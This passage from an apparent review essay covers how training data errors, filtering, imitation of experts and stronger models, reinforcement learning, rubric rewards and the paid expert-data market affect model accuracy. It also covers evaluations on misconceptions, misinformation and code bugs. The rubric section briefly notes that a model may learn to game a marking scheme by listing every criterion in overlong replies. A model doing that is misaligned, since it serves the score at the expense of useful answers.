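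The gains from filtering therefore probably come mostly from removing worthless text. Filtering may also remove false pages that are badly written, but none of these comparisons measures that effect separately. Niklaus and colleagues report a result consistent with this. When two small models rewrote pages as mathematics problems, one got 57 percent of its equations right and the other 79 percent. Across all four formats, students trained on text from the less accurate model scored higher on average, 16.6 against 14.5. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the text's greater variety, since 76 percent of the other model's problems began with the same few characters. The students' mathematics scores were almost equal, as expected if the arithmetic mistakes were independent, though models this small may be too weak at mathematics to reveal any harm.

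Removing falsehoods directly should still help. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally made learning it harder, with exceptions in both directions. The removal has to come before training because the damage Tian and Rizoiu found was lasting.

Rewriting could add false statements or remove them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks adding invented claims, and they didn't check the rewrites. Their 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless chose the true answer on 26.6 percent of questions that invite popular misconceptions, up from 23.4 percent without rewritten pages.

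### What filtering can lose

A strict filter leaves less text, so training repeats the same pages more often. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 144 billion tokens. One run went through the best tenth of a collection of pages about ten times, and the model scored 34.5 on the 22 tests. Another applied the same filter to a collection twice as large, went through the selected pages about five times, and produced a score of 35.6. Keeping a fifth of the smaller collection instead of a tenth raised the score from 34.5 to 35.1, but in a run one fifth as long, the same change lowered the score from 28.9 to 28.2. These differences are small, but they suggest that the best threshold depends on how long training lasts.

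A filter can also remove variety that a model needs. Mi and colleagues suspect that cleaning removed informal language, which would explain why their models got worse at predicting everyday scenes. Many expert interactions are informal, so a filter may keep an encyclopedia article about engines and discard a mechanic's forum exchange with a car owner.

An experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues shows that, despite the worry about strictness, a stricter filter can beat a looser one when there is enough text to avoid repetition. They report that a model trained on the top 1 percent of a web crawl, according to one filter, got 53.8 percent of school science questions right, while one trained on the top 20 percent, chosen with an earlier filter, got 50.1. The top 20 percent served as the "high-quality" reference set, but it was also filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered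 web pages beat text that people selected by hand.

Bad text can be useful if the developer plans to correct the model later. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first, but their internal representations of toxicity were also more distinct, which made it easier to suppress. After the researchers adjusted the models' internal states, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan text, around 10 percent, were less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone.

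This resembles the benefit of source labels, but it is uncertain whether it holds for false medical advice. Unlike abuse, which is usually recognisable from its wording, a popular misconception can read just like good advice.

### Whether expert authorship matters

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expert authorship. Educational pages differ from rejected ones in subject, style, layout and length as well as authorship, and the filters don't use information about the author's qualifications. A fair test would train two models on answers to the same questions, one on answers from specialists and the other on answers from laypeople, with both sets edited into the same style.

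DCLM's filter gives some reason to doubt that authorship explains the gains so far. Its examples of good text were high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and language models' responses to instructions. In DCLM's tests, this filter beat one that selected pages resembling Wikipedia's. The examples share a clear question-and-answer form, and neither set was written by verified experts. Small datasets that experts write for use after pretraining are different because the developer knows who wrote them.

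The academic pages that Mi and colleagues collected probably contain much more expert writing than an ordinary crawl, and about a third of the raw text was medical. A model trained on the uncleaned text averaged 2.3 points less than one trained on DCLM's general web text, and both models scored close to chance on medical licensing questions. Mi and colleagues caution that comparing academic pages with general datasets isn't entirely fair, and the tests cover far more than academic subjects. Still, a large supply of mostly academic text was not enough for a model of this size to do well on the medical questions.

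## Training on experts' demonstrations and judgements

After pretraining, developers can pay experts directly and choose what they do. A cardiologist could spend a paid hour in four ways.

| Use of the hour | What the cardiologist produces | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a model answer | The best reply to a patient's question | The model learns to predict the reply |
| Recording a task | Every step from opening a patient's file to finishing the letter | The model learns to predict the steps |
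| Grading attempts | Scores for answers that the model wrote | Answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely |
| Writing a marking scheme | A list of what a good answer must include and avoid | Software scores new attempts against the list |

Model answers and recordings can be used for imitation learning, while grades and marking schemes can be used for reinforcement learning. A grade covers only an attempt that the cardiologist has read, but a program that can apply a marking scheme reliably can score millions of attempts without the cardiologist.

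### Copying a stronger chatbot

Most public research on imitation uses a stronger language model in place of a human expert, because its answers cost far less than a person's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

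But on factual questions with short answers in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. The crowd workers had no special knowledge of the subjects and could miss confidently stated mistakes, much like the social scientists who couldn't tell Collins from a physicist.

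Imitation worked better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score rose to 27 percent. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, and that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take far more imitation data or a better pretrained model.

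Experts' answers pose a further problem if they contain facts that the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether a Google model ever answered them correctly over many tries, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly. As it did, it got worse at other questions, and a simple equation fitted the change well:

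accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of familiar examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unfamiliar examples learned)

A model would score about 44 percent after learning a training set of only familiar facts, and about 29 percent after learning one of only unfamiliar facts. Stopping training early avoided most of this drop, but by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

When a model is trained on new facts, they seem to interfere with its stored facts about similar things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a model that had learned that an invented place called Bergadena was in Greece made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A common explanation had been that such training teaches a model to guess,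 but if that were all it had learned, the kind of name shouldn't have mattered.

In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew from 93 to 78 percent. A penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions reduced the drop to 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. So training on specialists' answers can add knowledge with little forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to do it.

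### A thousand worked solutions

Two studies from early 2025 made imitation look much more powerful. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, with long solutions written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes. It raised the number of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 8 to 15 out of 30. The model solved 17 when the researchers also made it work for longer by replacing its attempts to stop with the word "Wait".

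Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 solutions written by people and language models, raising its AIME score from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. The two studies sampled answers differently, so their starting scores differ. A model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from an older collection scored only 6.5 percent.

Muennighoff and colleagues think the ability to reason was already in the pretrained model and their examples only activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this view of the same experiment. Several results support it:

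- An automatic grader accepted only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning right answers.
- Training on all 59,000 solutions in the original pool brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.
- When Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 solutions, it scored only 10 percent on the AIME. Its pretraining had included less good mathematical text.

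But a lot of work preceded the training on a thousand examples. Both groups started from a version of Qwen that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ye, Huang and colleagues chose their problems from tens of millions, using strong models to discard the easy ones. Many of the solutions came from models that had learned their style of reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the small sets may have passed on a method that models had not discovered by imitation.

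*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a larger fine-tuning set still helps, though adding examples stops helping on the hardest questions. Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising well after the first thousand examples, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only selects a format.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the dispute into a measurement. They define how much a model θ still lacks for a task as the length of the shortest program P that gets it to a chosen score δ:

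C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters, or just a prompt. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of 25,000 words of plain text, was enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a model straight after pretraining could take megabytes or gigabytes, but after the developer trained the model further, a far shorter program achieved the same performance.

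On this measure, both sides are partly right. Pretraining supplies most of the information, but users may not be able to get it from the model without a lot of further training. A thousand solutions can't replace knowledge missing from pretraining, as the older Qwen model's results show.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to solutions by human experts. Ye, Huang and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, regardless of who wrote them. Training on the best level gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst. The best solutions explained each step and repeatedly checked the work, but experts often leave such explanations and checks out of their finished writing. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), models did best after training on another model's long, untidy reasoning about the timing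 of events. Correct steps generated by an algorithm helped about as little as deliberately wrong ones. Experts may therefore need to write differently when teaching a model than when teaching a person.

### How scored attempts can surpass the demonstrator

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt but no example of a good one. In Karpathy's case, a model tries a problem a hundred times and succeeds three times. A common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each score r with the average of the group, r̄, and divides by s, the standard deviation of the group's scores:

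advantage = (r − r̄) / s

When successes score 1 and failures score 0, and three of a hundred attempts at a problem succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +5.7 and each failure about −0.2. Training then makes the steps in the successes much more likely and the steps in the failures slightly less likely. If all hundred attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

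Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

p_new(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Σ p(y′) e^(r(y′)/β)

A perfect copy of the hundred writers gives the right advice about nosebleeds 35 percent of the time, and sampling at a low temperature makes it right less often. Suppose we train the model with a scorer that gives 1 to the right advice and 0 to everything else. The model is then right 80 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 97 percent at β = 0.25. Scoring can therefore remove a shared error that a vote among the same writers could not.

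The scorer doesn't need to be able to do the task. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won a game, even if they couldn't have found the winning moves themselves.

DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict strong human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online server. It predicted 57 percent of the moves correctly. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and made the moves from won games more likely. The resulting network beat the network trained only on human moves in more than 80 percent of their games. AlphaGo, which also searched through possible continuations, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

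In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, giving it only the rules. It started by playing random moves. It used search to improve on its network's first choice of move, then trained the network to predict the improved choice and the winner of the game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. In Go, at least, imitating experts as accurately as possible wasn't the best way to learn to play. But every game of Go can be scored correctly and automatically, and one side wins even when both play at random. A model that drafts a contract gets no such score, and a beginner's attempts at a hard legal problem may all fail.

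### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked examples by training a language model to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15 percent, while further fine-tuning on worked examples lowered it to 3.4 percent.

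The gap was larger for city navigation. The model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its per-step accuracy from 81 to 92 percent, but fine-tuning reduced it to 1 percent.

The title overstates how generally the result holds. All the training examples in each task used one rule, which encourages a model to memorise that rule. The 817 solutions in LIMO were more varied, and training on them also raised scores on science questions from 48 to 67 percent. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed without some fine-tuning first, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score.

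Later work shows more clearly what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contribute. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter model and nearly 7,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They copied six kinds of mistake that a model had made, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and inserted them into between 10 and 100 percent of the solutions. They fine-tuned the model on each version, then applied reinforcement learning with the correct final answers.

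| Training | Problems solved in at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuning with every example corrupted (average) | 13.8% |
| Correct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.7% |
| Every example corrupted, then reinforcement learning (average) | About 60% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 35.0% |
| Eight very short wrong sums, then reinforcement learning | 69.3% |

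Even when every demonstration contained the same kind of mistake, training the model on its own scored attempts almost completely removed the mistake's effect. The eight wrong sums showed how to lay out an answer but contained no useful mathematics. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learned the form of an answer from fine-tuning and found the method through reinforcement learning.

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. For example, eight correct sums led to 60.9 percent, and it is hard to see why correct sums should do worse than wrong ones. The experiment also had an answer key of 7,473 correct results, and the model already solved 22 percent of problems in one attempt before any of this training, so reinforcement learning had many successes to build on.

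### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that has to succeed before it can learn might only become more reliable at what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this in 2025. They let models try each problem up to hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

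1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them with many attempts. For example, an original model might solve each of two problems 1 percent of the time, and training might raise the success rate to 90 percent on one and lower it to zero on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt would rise from 1 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would have a 92 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model could solve only the first.

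Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 that an answer can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. When they used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained model stayed ahead of the original model however many attempts each was allowed. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt.

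Karan and Du's sampling method came close to the results of reinforcement learning without any training, which supports Yue's view. AlphaGo Zero shows that the limit isn't general, since a player that starts with random moves can hardly have had superhuman skill already. Short training runs on one kind of problem probably mostly concentrate existing ability, while long runs on varied tasks can add to it. The distinction matters less for expert competence, because a patient gets one answer, and a model that is right once in 256 attempts is no use unless something can pick out the right answer.

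### Marking schemes for medicine and law

Software can test a program by running it, but it can't check a diagnosis or a contract that way. Developers can instead use experts' marking schemes, usually called rubrics. In a June talk, Sun (2026), a researcher at Peking University, described a similar change in mathematics, where the basic unit of training data has shifted from a problem with its solution to a question with a way of checking the answer.

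OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, uses criteria written by 262 doctors to score a model's next reply in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total divided by the most points it could earn. A reply that loses more points than it gains gets a negative score.

A scheme for the nosebleed question might give 5 points for leaning forward, 5 for pinching the soft part of the nose, and 3 for saying when to get help, and subtract 8 for tilting the head back. A reply that gives only the first two pieces of advice scores 10 out of 13, or 77 percent. One that recommends only pinching the soft part of the nose and tilting the head back scores −3 out of 13, or about −23 percent.

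HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use the same kind of score in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from the data company Scale AI, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way on medical questions. Scoring each criterion improved the model's HealthBench results by up to about 30 percent, in relative terms, over having a grading model give a single overall mark. However, language models wrote the criteria from reference answers, so the gain doesn't show how much doctors' own criteria would add.

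Scale AI also published PRBench in 2025, another test, with 1,100 tasks in law and finance and more than 19,000 criteria from 182 professionals. A criterion in law may require a reply to name the right jurisdiction or warn about a deadline. No public experiment seems to have trained one model on exemplary answers written by lawyers and another on the same lawyers' marking schemes.

A model trained this way can outdo the expert who wrote the scheme, because checking an answer against a list is easier than remembering everything on it during a busy clinic. Several experts can also combine their lists. But the marks depend on what a reply contains, not on what happens to the patient. If the scheme's author believed in tilting the head back and awarded the only point for that advice, training at β = 0.5 would raise the share of the model's answers that give it from 50 to 88 percent. Training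 on marking schemes can correct the public's misconceptions, but it will teach the model the profession's own misconceptions more strongly than imitation would.

Schemes can also miss tacit knowledge, because experts have to put each criterion into words. A model may also learn to mention every point on the list in replies that are too long to be useful. When experts grade whole attempts instead, they can reject a reply without being able to explain why. But graders may know too little to judge well. Training on the preferences of the 2023 crowd workers, for example, would have rewarded confident style.

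### The market for experts' time in 2026

AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals' criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and *New York Magazine*. The feature follows Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who took work with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and within weeks she was on another, grading a chatbot's conversations with real users.

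Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* report from August. That averages about $133 each a day, or two to three hours' work at the $50 to $60 an hour offered in *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a Mercor job advertisement for graduates. Specialists can earn much more. The highest rates in the table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

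| Who | Work | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with a few years' experience | Questions, answers and evaluation materials | $50–60 an hour |
| Software engineers | Helping to train models (use not specified) | Up to $120 an hour |
| Condensed matter physicists | Helping to train models (use not specified) | $170 an hour |
| Civil rights attorneys | Helping to train models (use not specified) | Up to $400 an hour |

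These rates are offers, and perhaps few people earn the highest ones. On December 4, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The typical rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. The work is also insecure. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies including Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay.

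Chinese platforms focus more on recording tasks. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert. Professionals supply the materials for a job and explain how they would do it, usually for 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) per task. An architect in Shenzhen who showed a model how to write building proposals said, "Every task has to come from my actual work." Xpert says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts. Both platforms can refuse to pay for work they reject, and Siriser's terms let Alibaba sell what contributors submit without paying them again.

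China's government is encouraging this work through a plan for industry datasets, which the National Data Administration adopted on June 3, 2026. The plan calls for experts to do more of the annotation, both by writing examples for fine-tuning and by scoring outputs for reinforcement learning. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) lists "tackling annotation bottlenecks" as one of the plan's six actions. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026) translates an April draft, which treats data as a growing constraint on AI development in China.

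This spending shows what companies and governments expect from expert data, but it is weak evidence of what the data achieves, because a developer that fears falling behind may buy data before knowing whether it helps.

### Gain per hour of expert work

The published studies count examples rather than experts' hours, and mostly use examples written by models. Training on the 1,000 solutions in s1 helped the model solve seven more AIME problems, and adding another 58,000 solutions helped it solve about one more. For reinforcement learning, *LIMR* (2025) reports that 1,389 well-chosen mathematics problems worked as well as the full set of 8,523. Both results suggest that choosing examples carefully matters more than collecting many of them, at least in mathematics, where the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

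No one seems to have published a comparable curve for doctors or lawyers. A direct test would spend 1,000 hours of the same specialists' time on each of the four uses, train a copy of the same model on the data from each, and compare the four copies on real cases with known outcomes. At $100 an hour, the specialists would cost $400,000, about a tenth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

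## Observations of released models

Developers rarely publish the effect of a particular batch of expert data, but anyone can test the models they release. If errors in web text limit what a model can do, the limit should be clearest on subjects where popular belief is wrong.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. They tested their first questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Because of this selection, a TruthfulQA score doesn't estimate how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

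In tests by Lin and colleagues, the best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, while a person with internet access managed 94 percent. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The scoring partly explains the smaller models' advantage, because an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is useless. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question.

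To test whether the form of the questions explained the result, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to make ordinary trivia questions. Larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. The models had therefore most likely learned the misconceptions from their training text. The models also answered at a temperature of zero, where the theory predicts that shared errors do the most damage.

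Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much. But by January 2025 the trend had reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, written by the test's creators, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that larger models seemed to do better even straight after pretraining. It concluded that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level.

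A larger model may be better at learning that careful sources contradict a myth. It may also have been trained on the test's questions and answers, which have been online since 2021. Pretrained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement probably came from later training.

The multiple-choice versions also contain clues to the right answer. In the original one, several wrong options often paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. Its replacement offers only two answers, but *Judging by the Cover*, from September 2026, shows that a simple classifier that never saw the questions could still pick the true answer 68.9 percent of the time, using features such as length and hedging. For example, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Removing the most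 revealing pairs left the ranking of 14 models nearly unchanged, so the clues may matter more for the scores than for comparisons between models.

In May 2026, Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA*, a page that collects published results, listed scores of 81.9 for the open model Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Given the clues and the test's age, these scores are weak evidence that the models have overcome misconceptions in general.

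Comparisons with educated people are more informal. *Who believes more myths about humans* describes a test of an early version of ChatGPT on 48 popular myths about psychology. The model got 85 percent right, while final-year psychology students in a published study had scored 50 percent. On 23 statements about the brain and learning, it scored 87 percent, compared with 65 percent for college instructors.

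ChatGPT repeated the myth that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", which 95 percent of the psychology students believed. But it rejected the claim that subliminal messages sell products, which 83 percent of the students believed. What people believe can differ from what they write, though. Someone who believes in subliminal advertising may never write about it, while psychologists have published many pages debunking it.

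Newer tests cover more specialised misconceptions. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions on misconceptions about magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, and four other models got eight or nine right. Those four all missed the same question, which suggests a shared error. Ten questions are too few to rank the models.

*MedRedFlag* (2026) used health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88 percent of its answers and went along with it in 73 percent, so at least 61 percent did both. For example, a patient who asks how to taper a drug that is safe to stop at once might get a correction followed by a tapering schedule. In such cases the model has the right information, but its advice doesn't reflect it.

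### False claims in the news

Chatbots that search the web before answering can also repeat falsehoods from the pages they retrieve. Those pages become part of the prompt, so the error may not come from training.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data for filtering out false claims, regularly tests chatbots on false stories. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of responses in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Meanwhile, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose only from about 26 to 35 percent. In January 2026 the rate for 11 chatbots was above 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

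NewsGuard blames web search for the increase, and some of its examples support this. One question, in Mandarin, was how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. NewsGuard found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited a May 2026 article from Russian state media in its answer, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In April 2025, they put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, and 5 percent of the 416 answers supported the false claim. They criticise an earlier NewsGuard report for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

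In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues found that 8 percent of answers cited a network of pro-Kremlin sites, nearly always for questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. They conclude that the main cause was a lack of reliable pages on those details, and they found little evidence that Russia had successfully planted falsehoods in training data.

The newest comparison with search engines is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they failed completely 12 times out of 180, or 7 percent. Search engines failed 18 times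 out of 120, or 15 percent, even though they could pass with a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood.

| Test | Responses that repeated, supported or failed to challenge the false claim |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 18% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | More than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 7% |

These differences probably come more from the choice of questions and the scoring than from changes in the models. All the stories in NPR's test had first appeared since December 2025, so the chatbots must have relied heavily on what they retrieved. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

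False evidence can also change a model's view of a claim. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's average belief score for the most difficult set of false claims rose from 1.7 to 3.9 after three rounds of deceptive evidence. The evidence in the prompt largely overrode the initial doubt that GPT-5 had acquired in training.

Training text still matters for older stories. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from state influence campaigns. Of the 2,268 responses, 81 percent rejected the fabrication, 3 percent repeated it, and the rest left the matter unclear. The rejection rate was 93 percent for fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76 percent for the others.

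Fact-checkers tend to choose widely shared stories, which other outlets also cover, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. However, the models tended to echo the wording of published corrections that were available during their training, which suggests that they learned from the corrections. Corrections don't always work, and the British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity wrote about them.

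### Known bugs in code

Programming provides clearer evidence of copying, because researchers can compare a model's mistake with one a programmer once made. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Kevin Jesse and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the beginnings of programs in which a programmer had made a small error and later fixed it. Codex was up to twice as likely to reproduce the exact error as the corrected code.

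Liwei Guo and colleagues repeated this kind of test on seven models in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025). GPT-4 completed 12 percent of bug-prone passages correctly, compared with 30 percent of normal ones. Across the models, 44 percent of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. The models completed the code without searching the web, so they did not look these bugs up. They may have memorised them, or the surrounding code may have led them to make the same mistake as the programmer.

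The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks in 2025. It found a security flaw in 45 percent of the resulting code. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often, but it was hardly any more secure.

### Comparisons with experts

In early 2023, Peskoff and Stewart asked ten experts in fields from toxicology to opera to write questions for two chatbots and grade the answers (*Credible Without Credit*, 2023). They put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two of five grades for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two. Almost all the answers were fluent, but only three experts would have recommended ChatGPT for professional use. Answers to specialised questions were only slightly less accurate than answers to common ones.

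Models have improved a great deal since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, although some of that test's official answers are wrong. Tests based on real work measure expert competence better.

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare a model's work with an experienced peer's without knowing which is which. The best model in the original study won or tied in about 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it has released stronger models since. The graders judge the finished document but don't find out whether the brief would have won the case or the patient would have recovered.

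The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent matched or exceeded the professional's work on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

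This is a large increase for 13 months, but models still trail professionals at freelance project work. Even Fable 5.2's work fell short of the professional's on almost 59 percent of the projects.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, that was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

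Models have also produced results that no expert had written down. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The second example concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model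 found the core algorithm with no human input.

These two results are especially relevant because they contradict what experts had conjectured or assumed. A model that could only repeat the most common view in its training text would have supported the conjecture and the hypothesis. But the text also contained decades of methods and partial results, so the models may have combined pieces from many experts, as in Cunningham's example of Anna and Ben.

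Models also fall short of experts in fields where advice has to account for how someone will react to it. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with ten public health professionals. One pointed out that a model's advice to set clear boundaries with an abusive partner sounds reasonable but can provoke more violence. Others said that a safety plan should always come first and that leaving it out is harmful. These are experts' opinions of sample answers, so they don't measure how far behind the models are.

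### What caused the success

All of these models learned from large amounts of web text that contained errors, yet some of them matched skilled programmers or refuted a hypothesis that experts relied on. Models can therefore reach professional standards despite errors in their training text, at least in programming and mathematics.

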